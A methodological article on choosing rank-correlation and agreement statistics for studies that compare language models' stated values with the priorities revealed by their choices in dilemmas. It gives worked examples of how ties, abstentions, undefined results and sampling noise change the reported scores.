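# Choosing agreement statistics for AI consistency evaluations with abstentions and ties

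## What a consistency evaluation compares, and what ties and abstentions are

Statement-action consistency is the degree to which the values a language model endorses in the abstract match the priorities that its choices in concrete situations imply. If someone asks a model whether privacy or honesty matters more, it will often name one, and that answer is its *stated preference*. If the same model is given a case in which keeping a patient's secret means misleading the patient's family, the priority implied by the action it picks is its *revealed preference*.

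Safety researchers care whether a model's stated values match its choices because asking a model about its values is easier than observing how it acts. Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, want to use a model's values as an early warning of risky behaviour. Such a warning is of little use if it relies on the model's description of itself and the model's choices follow other priorities.

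Researchers usually summarize the comparison as one number, such as Spearman's ρ, which measures how similarly two lists order the same items, or Cohen's κ, which measures how often two sets of labels match beyond what chance would produce. Some studies use an F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms. All of these are simplest to use when every answer chooses one option. Many answers from language models don't, and the reported number can then depend on how the researchers handled those answers.

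### How an evaluation runs

In LitmusValues, Chiu and colleagues' evaluation, the model first answers 1,200 short questions, each asking it to choose between two of 16 values. It then chooses between two actions in each of 3,000 dilemmas. In one dilemma, an AI system discovers that another AI has manipulated its test results, but a shutdown would halt trials that are helping terminal patients. If the model chooses to report the manipulation, that counts as a win for truthfulness over the values behind the other action, such as protection.

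Both halves of that design use *forced choice*, meaning the prompt tells the model to pick one of the two options and output nothing else. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) reran it with *expanded choice* in *Mind the Gap*. One of their abstract questions adds "They should be weighted equally" and "It depends / I cannot decide" to the two values, and their dilemmas add "Equal" and "Depends". In either format, an answer that picks one side is *decisive*.

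The two responses being compared must also come from separate conversations. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) start a new conversation for every prompt, because a model that can see its earlier statement often adjusts its later answer to match, which would inflate the measured consistency.

### Four levels of comparison

In an invented example, a researcher tests a model on four values: truthfulness (T), privacy (P), care (C) and learning (L). For each pair of values, the researcher asks three abstract questions and matches each question with one dilemma about the same conflict.

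| Values in conflict | Stated answers | Choices in dilemmas | Same answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness or privacy | T, T, P | P, T, P | 2 of 3 |
| Truthfulness or care | T, T, T | T, C, T | 2 of 3 |
| Truthfulness or learning | T, T, T | T, T, T | 3 of 3 |
| Privacy or care | P, P, C | C, P, P | 1 of 3 |
| Privacy or learning | P, P, P | P, P, P | 3 of 3 |
| Care or learning | C, C, L | C, L, C | 1 of 3 |

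Compared *answer by answer*, the model does what it said in 12 of 18 cases, or 67 percent. This comparison requires every answer to have a natural counterpart, and in many studies some answers have none.

To compare *pair by pair*, the researcher takes the majority answer in each cell and checks whether the verdicts match. They match for five of the six pairs, or 83 percent. Majority voting can create disagreement, as it does for the remaining pair, truthfulness against privacy, where the verdicts differ even though two of the three individual answers matched. It can also hide disagreement, as it does for privacy against care, where the verdicts match even though only one individual answer did.

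To compare the results *ranking by ranking*, the researcher counts how often each value wins in each set of questions and sorts the values by their wins. In the abstract questions, truthfulness wins 8 of its 9 comparisons, privacy 6, care 3 and learning 1. In the dilemmas, privacy wins 7, truthfulness 6, care 4 and learning 1. The two rankings differ only in the order of the top two values, so Spearman's ρ is 0.8, on a scale from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones.

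A *rate-by-rate* evaluation compares frequencies. Gu and colleagues estimate how often a model follows a principle across ten paraphrases of a general question and across concrete variants, then take the absolute difference between the two rates. The invented model favours truthfulness over privacy in 67 percent of abstract questions and 33 percent of dilemmas, a gap of 33 points. The gap is also 33 points for truthfulness against care and zero for the other four pairs, so the mean is 11. Privacy against care has a gap of zero even though two of its three answers changed, because the changes cancelled out.

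Gu and colleagues also report the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another. For each option, it multiplies the revealed rate by the logarithm of the ratio of the revealed rate to the stated rate, then sums the results. With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.23 for truthfulness against privacy. For truthfulness against care it is infinite, because the model never chose care in the abstract and the formula divides by zero. Adding a small constant to the empty cell avoids this, but the score then depends partly on the constant. Even without any abstentions, the same 36 answers could be reported as 67 percent consistent or as having a correlation of 0.8.

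### From choices to a ranking: win rates and Elo

The *win rate* in the example is the share of a value's comparisons that it wins. This is a fair measure when every value is compared with every other equally often, as in a full set of abstract questions. In dilemmas, however, several values may support the same action, and one value may be compared mostly with values that usually lose, which would inflate its win rate.

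Elo ratings, which come from chess, correct for the strength of the opposition. After each comparison a value's rating R changes by this rule:

R_new = R + K(S − E), where E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_opponent − R)/400))

S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, E is the win probability that the current ratings predict, and K sets the size of the step. With K at 32, a value that beats an equally rated opponent gains 16 points and the opponent loses 16. A value that beats an opponent rated 400 points higher gains 29, because its predicted win probability was only 9 percent.

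Sequential updating produces somewhat different ratings when the same results are processed in a different order. The Bradley–Terry model avoids this by fitting all the comparisons at once. It assigns each item a strength, and the probability of a win depends on the difference between two strengths. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) fits such a model and converts the strengths to the Elo scale. It also includes a term for the tendency to pick whichever option comes first (or second), which was large in several of the AI models. Without that term, a tendency to choose by position can be mistaken for a preference about content.

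Mahajan and colleagues rank stated preferences by win rate and revealed preferences by Elo, leaving neutral answers out of both. They then convert the Elo ratings to ranks from 1 to 16, which discards the distances between ratings. Two values rated 1,001 and 1,000 get different ranks, just as two values 200 points apart do, so a near-tie becomes a strict order before anyone computes a correlation.

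### Six ways to end up without a clear answer

A spreadsheet of results may show the same blank for different events. In the table below, the question is whether privacy or care should take priority when they conflict.

| Event | Example | What a researcher can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | "They matter equally." | The values carry about the same weight |
| "It depends" | "Care if someone is in danger, otherwise privacy." | The model has a priority rule, but a finer one than the question allows |
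| Inability to decide | "Both claims are strong and I can't put one above the other." | Both values matter, and the model has no settled order between them |
| Refusal | "As an AI, I don't take positions on this." | Which questions the model declines, and little about either value |
| Unparseable output | The reply "C" to a question that offers A and B | A failure of format, or of the software that reads the reply |
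| Question never asked | No dilemma sets privacy against care | Nothing about the model |

Only the "equal" answer is a *tie*. "It depends", inability to decide and refusal are *abstentions*, and the last two rows are missing data. The *neutrality rate* that some studies report is the share of responses that are "equal" or "it depends".

Indifference and inability to decide are the easiest to confuse. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, distinguish them with two versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit one of two targets. In the first, you choose between sparing an old sandwich and sparing a plastic bag, and you have no priority that favors either. In the second, you choose between sparing your mother and sparing 1,000 people, and you have strong priorities on both sides. The two cases respond differently to a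 small change in the options. Putting a coin in the plastic bag makes the first choice easy, but adding a 1,001st person hardly settles the second. Coding both as "equal" would therefore be wrong about the second case.

How much it matters to separate conflict from indifference depends on the purpose. In simulations, Flanigan and Si found that letting people report indecision greatly reduced the number of questions needed to learn their preferences, and that even a generic "undecided" option, which merges conflict with indifference, could help a good deal. Merging them is a bigger problem when an evaluation is meant to describe a model's values. The expanded-choice prompts of Mahajan and colleagues put "it depends" and "cannot decide" into one option, so readers cannot tell from the counts whether a model has a conditional rule or no rule.

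Forcing a choice does not remove any of these states. An indifferent model still has to output something, and its answer may depend on the order of the options. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) describes presenting every pair in both orders and in several wordings as a precaution. An answer that flips with the order is some evidence of a weak preference, but a strong bias toward one position produces the same pattern.

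A model may not abstain even when it is given the option. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which models received a set of preferences that left two bundles of items incomparable, so "can't decide" was the correct reply. Two models almost never gave that reply, though they correctly answered every matched question that had a definite solution. A decisive answer is therefore weak evidence that a model has a settled preference order.

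An abstention can express a preference. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave models written medical cases with three possible actions: diagnose the illness, rule it out, or defer. They then estimated the penalties for a false alarm, a missed illness and a deferral that best explained each model's decisions. A model that frequently defers behaves as if deferring were less bad than making a mistake, so discarding its deferrals as missing data would remove part of its preference.

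For output that fits no option, Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, define a *completeness index* as the probability that the model's next token (a word or piece of a word) is one of the option labels. A low value could come from an undecided model or from one that often begins its replies with "Sure".

Pairs that were never shown are the largest category in some designs. Wang and colleagues compared 200 questions that a model might prefer to answer. These form 19,900 possible pairs, and each model saw 900 of them. Showing only some pairs is sensible because a Bradley–Terry fit can estimate the rest from the questions' strengths. But those estimates come from the fit, and an unobserved pair should never count as a tie.

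### Whether a hypothetical choice reveals a preference

Researchers disagree about whether the dilemma half of such an evaluation measures revealed preference. Gu and colleagues apply the term to decisions in contextualised scenarios, and Chiu and colleagues do much the same. Buchanan and Foster go further and count a single output token, the choice between two hypothetical portfolios, as a revealed preference. One argument for this usage is that a language model receives most situations as text, so a detailed scenario resembles its ordinary work far more than a questionnaire resembles a person's life. Scenarios also let researchers change one detail at a time.

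Wang and colleagues reject this use of "revealed" because, in their view, the trolley cases of Gu and colleagues were "not an actual choice that the model plausibly inferred it was facing". Their own experiments require the model to carry out the task it picks, so that the choice has a consequence. Economists' usage supports them. *Foundations of Stated Preference Elicitation* (Ben-Akiva, McFadden and Train, 2019) classes choices from hypothetical menus as a stated-preference method. *Econometrics of Stated Preferences* reserves "revealed" for choices in actual markets, though it defends hypothetical data as cheap and sometimes the only data available.

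One experiment gives the narrower usage some support. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven models choose between hypothetical outcomes in four domains, such as animals and policy, and fitted a separate ranking for each model in each domain. On average, these rankings predicted 94 percent of held-out choices, yet the prospect of a preferred outcome did not reliably make the models work better. This experiment measured effort rather than choice, so it does not prove that the models would have chosen differently with something at stake. It does show that a model's hypothetical choices can follow a ranking that does not guide its other behaviour. Most studies of statement-action consistency still use the broad sense, and they usually measure the gap between two kinds of written answer.

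### Association and agreement

*Association* is whether two sets of results rise and fall together, while *agreement* is whether they are the same. Suppose each of four values conflicts with a user's instructions in ten abstract questions and ten dilemmas. A model sides with truthfulness 9 times, privacy 8, care 7 and learning 6 in the abstract questions, but only 4, 3, 2 and 1 times in the dilemmas. The values rank in the same order in both sets, so Spearman's ρ is 1. But the majority verdicts disagree on all four values, because the model usually favored the value in the abstract questions and the instructions in the dilemmas. The rate for each value also differs by 50 percentage points between the two sets.

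Correlations between rates also do not detect constant errors. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) scores models' predictions of their own behaviour by the Pearson correlation between predicted and measured rates, as a proxy for ranking accuracy. A model that overestimated every rate by 20 points would still get a perfect score.

Matched answers can also agree closely when the rank correlation is low. Suppose a model answers 100 abstract questions and 100 matched dilemmas for each of four values, and sides with the values 99, 98, 97 and 96 times in the questions and 96, 97, 98 and 99 times in the dilemmas. At least 95 percent of its matched answers agree for every value, but Spearman's ρ between the two sets of counts is −1. The 95 percent is the better guide to whether to trust that model with medical records, because the correlation rests on differences of one to three answers in a hundred.

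## The mathematics of rank correlation when many items are tied

A rank correlation measures how closely two lists agree on the order of the same items. Two items with equal scores have no order, so every coefficient needs a rule for ties. The choice of rule hardly matters when there are few ties. But a model that gives most values the same rating can score 0.6 under one common rule and 1 under another for the same answers.

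An invented example shows where the difference comes from. A model rates six values, A to F, for importance on a three-point scale and gives the scores 3, 2, 2, 2, 2, 1. It puts A first and F last, and doesn't separate the four in between. A researcher then scores the same values from the model's choices in dilemmas, with three possible results:

- In case (a), the revealed scores are 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1. The choices put all six values in a strict order, which never contradicts the stated ratings.
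- In case (b), the revealed scores are identical to the stated ones, ties included.
- In case (c), all six revealed scores are equal, so the choices favor no value over any other.

A list of n items contains N = n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so six items form 15 pairs. Each pair falls into one of five groups.

| Pairs | Symbol | (a) | (b) | (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same order in both lists (concordant) | P | 9 | 9 | 0 |
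| Opposite orders (discordant) | Q | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tied in the stated scores only | T_s | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Tied in the revealed scores only | T_r | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Tied in both | T_sr | 0 | 6 | 6 |

The stated ratings tie all six pairs among B, C, D and E and order the other nine pairs. No pair is discordant in any of the three cases, so any difference between two coefficients in this example comes from how they treat ties.

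### One numerator, several denominators

Most of the pair-based coefficients start from P − Q, the surplus of concordant over discordant pairs, and differ in what they divide it by. Kendall (1938), in *A new measure of rank correlation*, proposed the original τ. With ties present, its simplest form, τ-a, divides by all the pairs:

τ-a = (P − Q) / N

That gives 9/15, or 0.60, in case (a). It also gives 0.60 in case (b), although the two lists there are identical, because the six tied pairs stay in the denominator and add nothing to the numerator. In case (c) it gives 0/15, or 0.

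Goodman and Kruskal's gamma drops every pair that has a tie in either list:

gamma = (P − Q) / (P + Q)

Gamma also has the same value in cases (a) and (b), though that value is 9/9, or 1. In case (c) no pair is ordered in both lists, so gamma is 0/0, which is undefined.

Kendall's τ-b lies between the two. It divides by the geometric mean of the number of pairs untied in the stated scores and the number untied in the revealed scores.

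τ-b = (P − Q) / √[(P + Q + T_r)(P + Q + T_s)]

The first bracket includes T_r because a pair tied only in the revealed scores still has a stated order. In case (a) the formula gives 9/√(9 × 15), or 0.77, and in case (b) 9/√(9 × 9), or 1. In case (c) the second bracket is zero, so the result is again 0/0. Statistical software widely uses τ-b, as *Evaluating individualized treatment effect predictions* (2022) notes, so a paper that reports "Kendall's τ" without a letter probably used τ-b.

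Stuart's τ-c is for lists with different numbers of levels. With k as the number of distinct scores in the list that has fewer of them,

τ-c = 2(P − Q) / [n²(k − 1)/k]

Half of the quantity in square brackets is the number of untied pairs that n items would form if they were spread evenly over k levels. For six items on three levels, that is 12. The model's ratings bunch in the middle and form only 9 untied pairs, so τ-c is 9/12, or 0.75, in both case (a) and case (b). In case (c), k is 1 and the result is 0/0. τ-c can reach ±1 only if the levels hold equal numbers of items. *Evaluating individualized treatment effect predictions* describes it as reaching ±1 when n is a multiple of k, but case (b) meets that condition and gives 0.75. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) gives the formula without the factor of 2, which halves every value.

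Somers' D is asymmetric. It divides by the pairs that have an order in one chosen list, so it has two versions:

D(revealed given stated) = (P − Q) / (P + Q + T_r)

D(stated given revealed) = (P − Q) / (P + Q + T_s)

D(revealed given stated) covers the pairs on which the model stated a priority and measures how far its choices follow those priorities. In case (a) it is 9/9, or 1, because the choices follow every stated priority. D(stated given revealed) covers the pairs that the choices put in order and measures how far the stated priorities match that order. In case (a) it is 9/15, or 0.60, because the model stated no priority on six of those pairs. The two differ more sharply in case (c), where D(revealed given stated) is 0/9, or 0, because the model stated nine priorities and its choices reflected none of them. D(stated given revealed) is 0/0, which is undefined, because the choices revealed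 no priorities.

The product of the two versions is the square of τ-b, so τ-b mixes how well the choices follow the statements with how fully the statements cover the choices. In case (a) these values are 1 and 0.60, and τ-b, at 0.77, measures neither separately. Software usually labels one list the independent variable, and a researcher who enters the lists in the wrong order will get the other version without warning.

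### Spearman's ρ with averaged ranks

Spearman's ρ works on ranks instead of pairs. Tied items each receive the average of the ranks they would occupy. If B, C, D and E tie for ranks 2 to 5, each gets 3.5. ρ is then the Pearson correlation between the two lists of ranks. To compute it, we multiply each item's two deviations from the mean rank, add up the products, and divide the total by the square root of the product of the two sums of squared deviations.

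The mean rank of six items is 3.5, so the stated ranks deviate from it by −2.5, 0, 0, 0, 0 and 2.5, and the squared deviations sum to 12.5. In case (a), the revealed ranks deviate by −2.5, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, and the squared deviations sum to 17.5. Multiplying each item's two deviations gives a nonzero product only for A and F, and these products sum to 12.5. So ρ is 12.5/√(12.5 × 17.5), or about 0.85. In case (b), the two lists of ranks are the same, so ρ is 1. In case (c), every revealed rank is 3.5, so all the revealed deviations are zero and ρ is 0/0, which is undefined.

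Many textbooks give a shortcut for ρ that sums the squared rank differences, multiplies by 6, divides by n³ − n, and subtracts the result from 1. It is correct only when there are no ties. It gives 0.86 in case (a), a small error, but 0.64 in case (c), where the model's choices contain no order. A ρ well above zero for a list in which everything is tied may come from this formula.

Terminology also varies. Pohle, Wermuth and Weiß (2025), in *Asymptotic Inference for Rank Correlations*, call the averaged-rank correlation "grade correlation" and use "Spearman's ρ" for a version whose denominator ignores ties. That version would give 0.69 for the two identical lists in case (b). Statistical packages normally report the averaged-rank correlation as Spearman's ρ.

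### Coefficients that count a shared tie as agreement

Unlike the pair-based statistics so far, Emond and Mason's τ-x adds to its numerator when a pair is tied in both lists. Yoo, Escobedo and Skolfield (2018) explain in *A New Correlation Coefficient for Comparing and Aggregating Non-strict and Incomplete Rankings* that τ-x codes each list as a table with a cell for every ordered pair of different items. The cell for items i and j holds 1 if i ranks above j or level with it, and −1 if i ranks below. τ-x multiplies matching cells of the two tables and averages the products.

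Each pair of items appears twice, once in each direction. For a concordant pair both products are 1, and for a discordant pair both are −1. A pair tied in both lists has 1 in all four cells, so it counts like a concordant pair. A pair tied in only one list produces 1 in one direction and −1 in the other, which cancel. The formula therefore reduces to

τ-x = (P − Q + T_sr) / N

*Pair accuracy*, which Deutsch and colleagues proposed for evaluating automatic metrics of translation quality, is the share of pairs on which the two lists give the same verdict, whether that verdict is an order or a tie:

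pair accuracy = (P + T_sr) / N

τ-x and pair accuracy both equal 9/15 (0.60) in case (a), 15/15 in case (b), and 6/15 (0.40) in case (c). They agree because the example has no discordant pairs. A discordant pair lowers τ-x twice as much as a pair tied in only one list, whereas pair accuracy counts each as one error. τ-x ranges from −1 to 1 and pair accuracy from 0 to 1.

| Statistic | (a) Strict order | (b) Identical lists | (c) All equal |
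|---|---|---|---|
| τ-a | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| τ-b | 0.77 | 1 | 0/0 |
| τ-c | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0/0 |
| Gamma | 1 | 1 | 0/0 |
| D(revealed given stated) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D(stated given revealed) | 0.60 | 1 | 0/0 |
| Spearman's ρ | 0.85 | 1 | 0/0 |
| τ-x | 0.60 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Pair accuracy | 0.60 | 1 | 0.40 |

### What each rule assumes about a tie

*The Treatment of Ties in Ranking Problems* (Kendall, 1945) compares two existing treatments of ties, one by Woodbury and one by the statistician who published as Student, and explains when each is the better choice. *The Treatment of Ties in AP Correlation* (Urbano and Marrero, 2017) describes the situations that motivate each treatment.

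Woodbury's treatment, which became τ-a, assumes that one list is the true order and has no ties. An observer tries to reproduce that order and sometimes ties two items that should have been distinguished. Such a pair stays in the denominator but adds nothing to the numerator. τ-a then equals the average τ over every way of breaking the ties. In case (a) there are 24 ways to order B to E. The best matches the revealed order and gives a τ of 1, while the worst reverses all six tied pairs and gives (9 − 6)/15, or 0.20. Each tied pair is in the correct order in half of the 24 orderings, so the average is 0.60.

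Student's treatment of ties, which became τ-b, assumes two observers and no true order. If either observer ties two items, we can't measure their agreement on that pair. If an observer ties every item, τ-a is 0, which is no better than guessing, but τ-b is undefined because there are no untied pairs to compare.

Stated and revealed preferences fit Student's situation better, since neither list is the standard for judging the other. Woodbury's is reasonable when a researcher wants to know how well the model's stated preferences predict its choices. In that case, a model that rates B to E equally has failed to predict how its choices rank them.

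Averaging over tie-breaks also hides how much τ can vary with the way the ties are broken. Tsatsanis (2025), in the bachelor's thesis *Quantifying Uncertainty due to Ties in Rank Correlation Coefficients*, proposes reporting the lowest and highest τ that any way of breaking the ties could produce. One of its examples has five items and a three-way tie in each list. τ-a is 0.50, τ-c 0.60 and τ-b 0.71, which many readers would take as evidence of a real correlation, but one way of breaking the ties gives a τ of 0 and another gives 1. Tsatsanis also found wide ranges in rankings where τ-a and τ-b were 0.9 or higher. For the six-value example, the range is 0.20 to 1 in cases (a) and (b), and −1 to 1 in case (c). Such a range is informative only if the ties conceal a real order, which they do not if the model truly ranks B to E equally.

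Gamma ignores tied pairs, so it doesn't penalize a ranking for leaving items tied. Ferrer-i-Cancho and Namboodiripad (2023), in *Swap distance minimization in SOV languages. Cognitive and mathematical foundations*, faced a similar problem when they compared theories about the six possible orders of subject, object and verb. One theory sorts the six orders into four levels of difficulty. A cruder one predicts only that a language's standard order is easier than the other five. In one set of acceptability ratings they tabulate, neither theory gets any pair backwards, so gamma would be 1 for both. τ-a is 0.87 for the detailed theory, which ranks 13 of the 15 pairs, and 0.33 for the crude one, which ranks 5. They used τ-a partly because adjusting for ties can inflate the vaguer theory's score.

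The same can happen with a model's values. Suppose a model ranks safety first and its 15 other values as equal. If safety also comes first in its choices in the dilemmas, gamma is 1, based on only 15 of the 120 pairs. That may be the right score for a researcher who wants to know whether the model's choices ever contradict its stated ranking, but it is a poor measure of how well the ranking predicts those choices.

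τ-x and pair accuracy rest on another reading, that tied items really are equal. Urbano and Marrero left this possibility for later work. Gazeel (2025), in *The Definition of a New Correlation Variant for Rankings With Ties*, another bachelor's thesis, starts from requirements that a distance between such lists should meet. The distance must be a sum over pairs, it must be zero only for identical lists, and a detour through a third list must never be shorter than the direct route. A one-sided tie must also cost no more than a full reversal. These conditions leave one thing open: the cost of a one-sided tie can lie anywhere between half the cost of a reversal and all of it.

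At the lower end of that range the formula is τ-x, and at the upper end it is pair accuracy, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. Gazeel chose the lower end after listing every possible ranking of two to seven items, with and without ties. With that choice, two rankings drawn at random from such a list score close to zero on average, and closer still as the rankings get longer. The result matches a distance that John Kemeny published in 1959, which counts a reversal as 2 and a one-sided tie as 1. For cases (a) and (c), the distances are 6 and 9, and τ-x is 1 minus the distance divided by 15.

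### How ties lower the highest possible score

Two lists can agree as far as their ties permit and still correlate well below 1. P − Q can't exceed P + Q, the number of pairs without a tie in either list, so τ-a can't exceed 1 minus the share of tied pairs. In the example, the stated ratings tie 6 of 15 pairs, so τ-a can't exceed 0.60 whatever the model does in the dilemmas. Sillitto (1947), in *The Distribution of Kendall Tau-Coefficient of Rank Correlation in Rankings Containing Ties*, gave formulas for the largest possible P − Q when one list has ties.

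τ-b and ρ are more forgiving, and both reach 1 when the two lists are identical, ties included. They fall short when the patterns of ties differ. In consistency evaluations the likely mismatch is a coarse stated list set against a revealed list without ties, because Elo ratings rarely come out exactly equal. If t of n values share one stated score and nothing else is tied, the ceilings are

highest τ-a = 1 − t(t − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

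highest τ-b = √(highest τ-a)

highest ρ = √[1 − (t³ − t) / (n³ − n)]

The ceilings for 16 values, the number in LitmusValues, are below. τ-x and pair accuracy have the same ceiling as τ-a because a revealed list without ties has no ties in common with the other list.

| Values sharing one stated score | τ-a, τ-x, pair accuracy | τ-b | ρ | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 16 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1 |
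| 8 of 16 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 1 |
| 12 of 16 | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 1 |
| 15 of 16 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 1 |

A few ties barely affect ρ. But when 12 of 16 values are tied, a model whose choices never contradict its statements can score at most 0.76. A model with no ties might also score 0.76 because its choices reverse some of its stated priorities, and ρ alone would not distinguish the two.

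The unadjusted ρ has a similar upper limit for counts with many zeros, such as the number of refusals on each topic. When the nonzero counts have almost no ties, *Spearman's rho for zero-inflated count data* (2025) gives this limit as 1 − p³, where p is the larger of the two lists' shares of zeros. If 80 percent of topics have no refusals, the unadjusted ρ can't exceed 0.49, even between two identical lists.

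When only one list has ties, dividing τ-b by its ceiling gives exactly gamma, which removes the penalty for vague predictions. Pohle and colleagues would not object, because they want a coefficient to reach 1 under perfect dependence whatever the ties. They rank gamma above τ-b because τ-b does not always reach 1 in that case. But Ferrer-i-Cancho and Namboodiripad were comparing predictions of different precision, where a lower ceiling for the vaguer prediction is useful.

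### Undefined and nearly undefined results

Software usually prints 0/0 as "NaN", for "not a number". In a consistency evaluation, this appears when a model treats all the values alike, for instance by answering "equal" to every comparison. The researcher has to decide how to handle the NaN, and the decision can change the headline figure.

Suppose a researcher computes τ-b separately for 20 topics and averages the results. The average is 0.70 on 12 topics, but on the other 8 the model's choices show no priorities, so τ-b is undefined. Dropping those 8 topics gives an overall average of 0.70, and counting them as zero gives 0.42. Researchers usually drop them, and Deutsch and colleagues warn that this rewards a system for producing ties on the hardest cases. But counting them as zero isn't always fair either. If the model also said that all the values were equal, its choices match its statements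 perfectly, and τ-x and pair accuracy are both 1, while τ-a is 0. τ-b is undefined even when an all-tied list is compared with itself, which Emond and Mason counted as a serious flaw.

A barely defined correlation is more dangerous than an undefined one because it looks normal. In case (c), ρ and gamma are both undefined, but a single extra win that lifts one value above the other five gives each a value. If the lifted value is A, which the model rated highest, ρ is 0.77 and gamma is 1. If it is F, ρ is −0.77 and gamma is −1. If it is one of the four in the middle, both are 0. One answer therefore determines the correlation's sign and size. It also changes pair accuracy, but only within the range 0.27 to 0.73. A researcher can spot the problem by counting the pairs that are untied in both lists. Here there are at most five.

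### The case for and against crediting shared ties

The best reason to credit shared ties is that a model can be committed to treating two values as equal. If it says privacy and care matter equally, and then sides with each about half the time, it has acted on its statement. τ-a and gamma give no credit for this, so they can't separate case (b), where the model treated B to E as equals, from case (a), where it ranked them. τ-x and pair accuracy do separate the two cases, and they always return a value. τ-b and ρ also separate them, but through the denominator, which is why they fail in case (c).

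The weaknesses appear when the lists disagree. Suppose the revealed scores are 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, so that the model's choices reverse every priority it stated. τ-b, ρ and gamma are all −1, but τ-x is (−9 + 6)/15, or −0.20, and pair accuracy is 0.40, the same as in case (c). These last two measures mask the complete reversal because they count the six shared ties as agreement. Gazeel gives a milder example, in which two reversed lists of five items with one shared tie score −0.8, and accepts this as a shortcoming that no simple change to the denominator would fix.

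Shared ties can also arise by chance. If two lists each have four of six values tied, randomly shuffling one list leaves an average of 2.4 of the 15 pairs tied in both, and the average τ-x is 0.16 instead of 0. With 12 of 16 values tied in each list, the average τ-x rises to 0.30. τ-a, τ-b and ρ average zero under the same shuffling. A τ-x of 0.3 could therefore reflect modest agreement for one model but only chance for another that answers "equal" more often. Gazeel's check that random rankings score near zero doesn't cover this, because it averages over all possible tie patterns, most of which have far fewer ties.

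Credit for matching ties is also only as reliable as the ties themselves. Two values that each won 7 of 15 comparisons may be equally important, or the researcher may have asked too few questions to separate them. A model that answers "it depends" isn't claiming that two values are equal, so a coder who records that answer as a tie will credit the model for matching one vague answer with another. With Elo ratings, the model will rarely get credit for a stated tie, because two values almost never have exactly the same rating.

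One remedy is to treat small differences as ties, but Urbano and Marrero point out that such ties are not transitive. If differences of up to 5 points count as ties, values rated 1,000 and 1,004 tie, and so do those rated 1,004 and 1,008, but 1,000 and 1,008 don't. We can still compute pair accuracy by counting the pairs one by one, but ρ can't represent these ties because no set of averaged ranks reproduces that pattern.

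### Sampling error with sixteen values

Even without ties, a correlation over a few items is imprecise. Pohle and colleagues show that when two lists are unrelated, the averaged-rank ρ varies around zero with a standard error of about 1/√n, whether or not there are ties. For 16 values the standard error is 0.25, so a ρ near zero has an approximate 95 percent interval of ±0.49 (1.96 standard errors). A study that reports a ρ of 0.3 has therefore not shown that statements and choices are related. Because n is the number of values, it stays at 16 even if the study asks 3,000 dilemmas instead of 300.

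The interval becomes lopsided as ρ moves further from zero, because ρ can't exceed 1. The usual solution is Fisher's transformation, z = ½ ln[(1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)], which stretches the scale near its ends. One computes the interval for z and converts it back to ρ. A ρ of 0.80 becomes a z of 1.10. If the standard error of z is 0.25, its interval runs from 0.61 to 1.59, which corresponds to a ρ between 0.54 and 0.92.

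Gamma needs particular care because ties make it vary more by chance. With no ties, the large-sample formulas of Pohle and colleagues give both gamma and τ-a a 95 percent range of ±0.33 for 16 unrelated values. If three quarters of the values share one stated score, the range widens to about ±0.57 for gamma and shrinks to ±0.25 for τ-a. The evidence is the same in both, since gamma divides the same numerator by a smaller number. But a gamma of 0.50 looks more impressive than the corresponding τ-a of 0.22, although neither is distinguishable from zero. These figures are rough at n = 16. They also assume independent items, which win rates aren't, because one value's win is another's loss.

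They assume, too, that the values are a sample from some larger population of values. That is sensible if the claim is that a model's statements predict its choices for values in general. Most studies choose their values deliberately, however, and many want to draw conclusions only about those. The 16 values are then fixed, and the uncertainty comes from the questions, since a different set of dilemmas would have given somewhat different scores. The natural method is to resample the questions:

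1. Draw abstract questions at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original set, and do the same for the dilemmas. Keep paraphrases and reversed versions of a question together, and draw matched questions and dilemmas as a unit.
2. Recompute every score, the two rankings and the correlation.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the results.

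More questions do narrow this interval. With enough questions, a researcher could know the correlation for these 16 values almost exactly but still know it only to within ±0.5 for values in general. Each resample adds noise to scores that were already noisy, so when the original correlation is high, the resampled ones tend to fall below it. The correlation may also be undefined in some resamples, and the researcher should report how many.

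### Unreliable scores lower the correlation

Noise in the scores does more than widen the interval. It also pulls the correlation itself toward zero, an effect known as *attenuation*. The size of the effect depends on *reliability*, the share of the variation in a set of scores that comes from real differences between the items and not from chance. If the errors in the two sets of scores are independent,

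observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of stated scores × reliability of revealed scores)

Independent errors cancel out of the covariance, the numerator of a correlation, but inflate both variances in the denominator. The expected correlation is therefore roughly the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. Since the true correlation can't exceed 1, this square root is the noise ceiling, the highest correlation that can be expected in the study. With reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.50, the ceiling is 0.63, and an observed correlation of 0.45 would imply a true one of about 0.71.

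If a model hardly distinguishes between values, its scores have low reliability even when the researcher asks many questions. In LitmusValues, 1,200 abstract questions each set two of 16 values against each other, so each value appears in about 150 questions if all appear equally often. A win rate near 50 percent then has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. If a model's true win rates have a standard deviation of 12 points across the values, the reliability is 144/(144 + 16), or 0.90. If the standard deviation is only 4 points, the reliability is 16/(16 + 16), or 0.50. If the revealed scores of this less differentiated model are just as noisy, the ceiling on the correlation between its stated and revealed scores is 0.50, even if its underlying priorities are the same in both formats. A ranking of models by their correlations can therefore simply reflect how strongly they differentiate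 between values.

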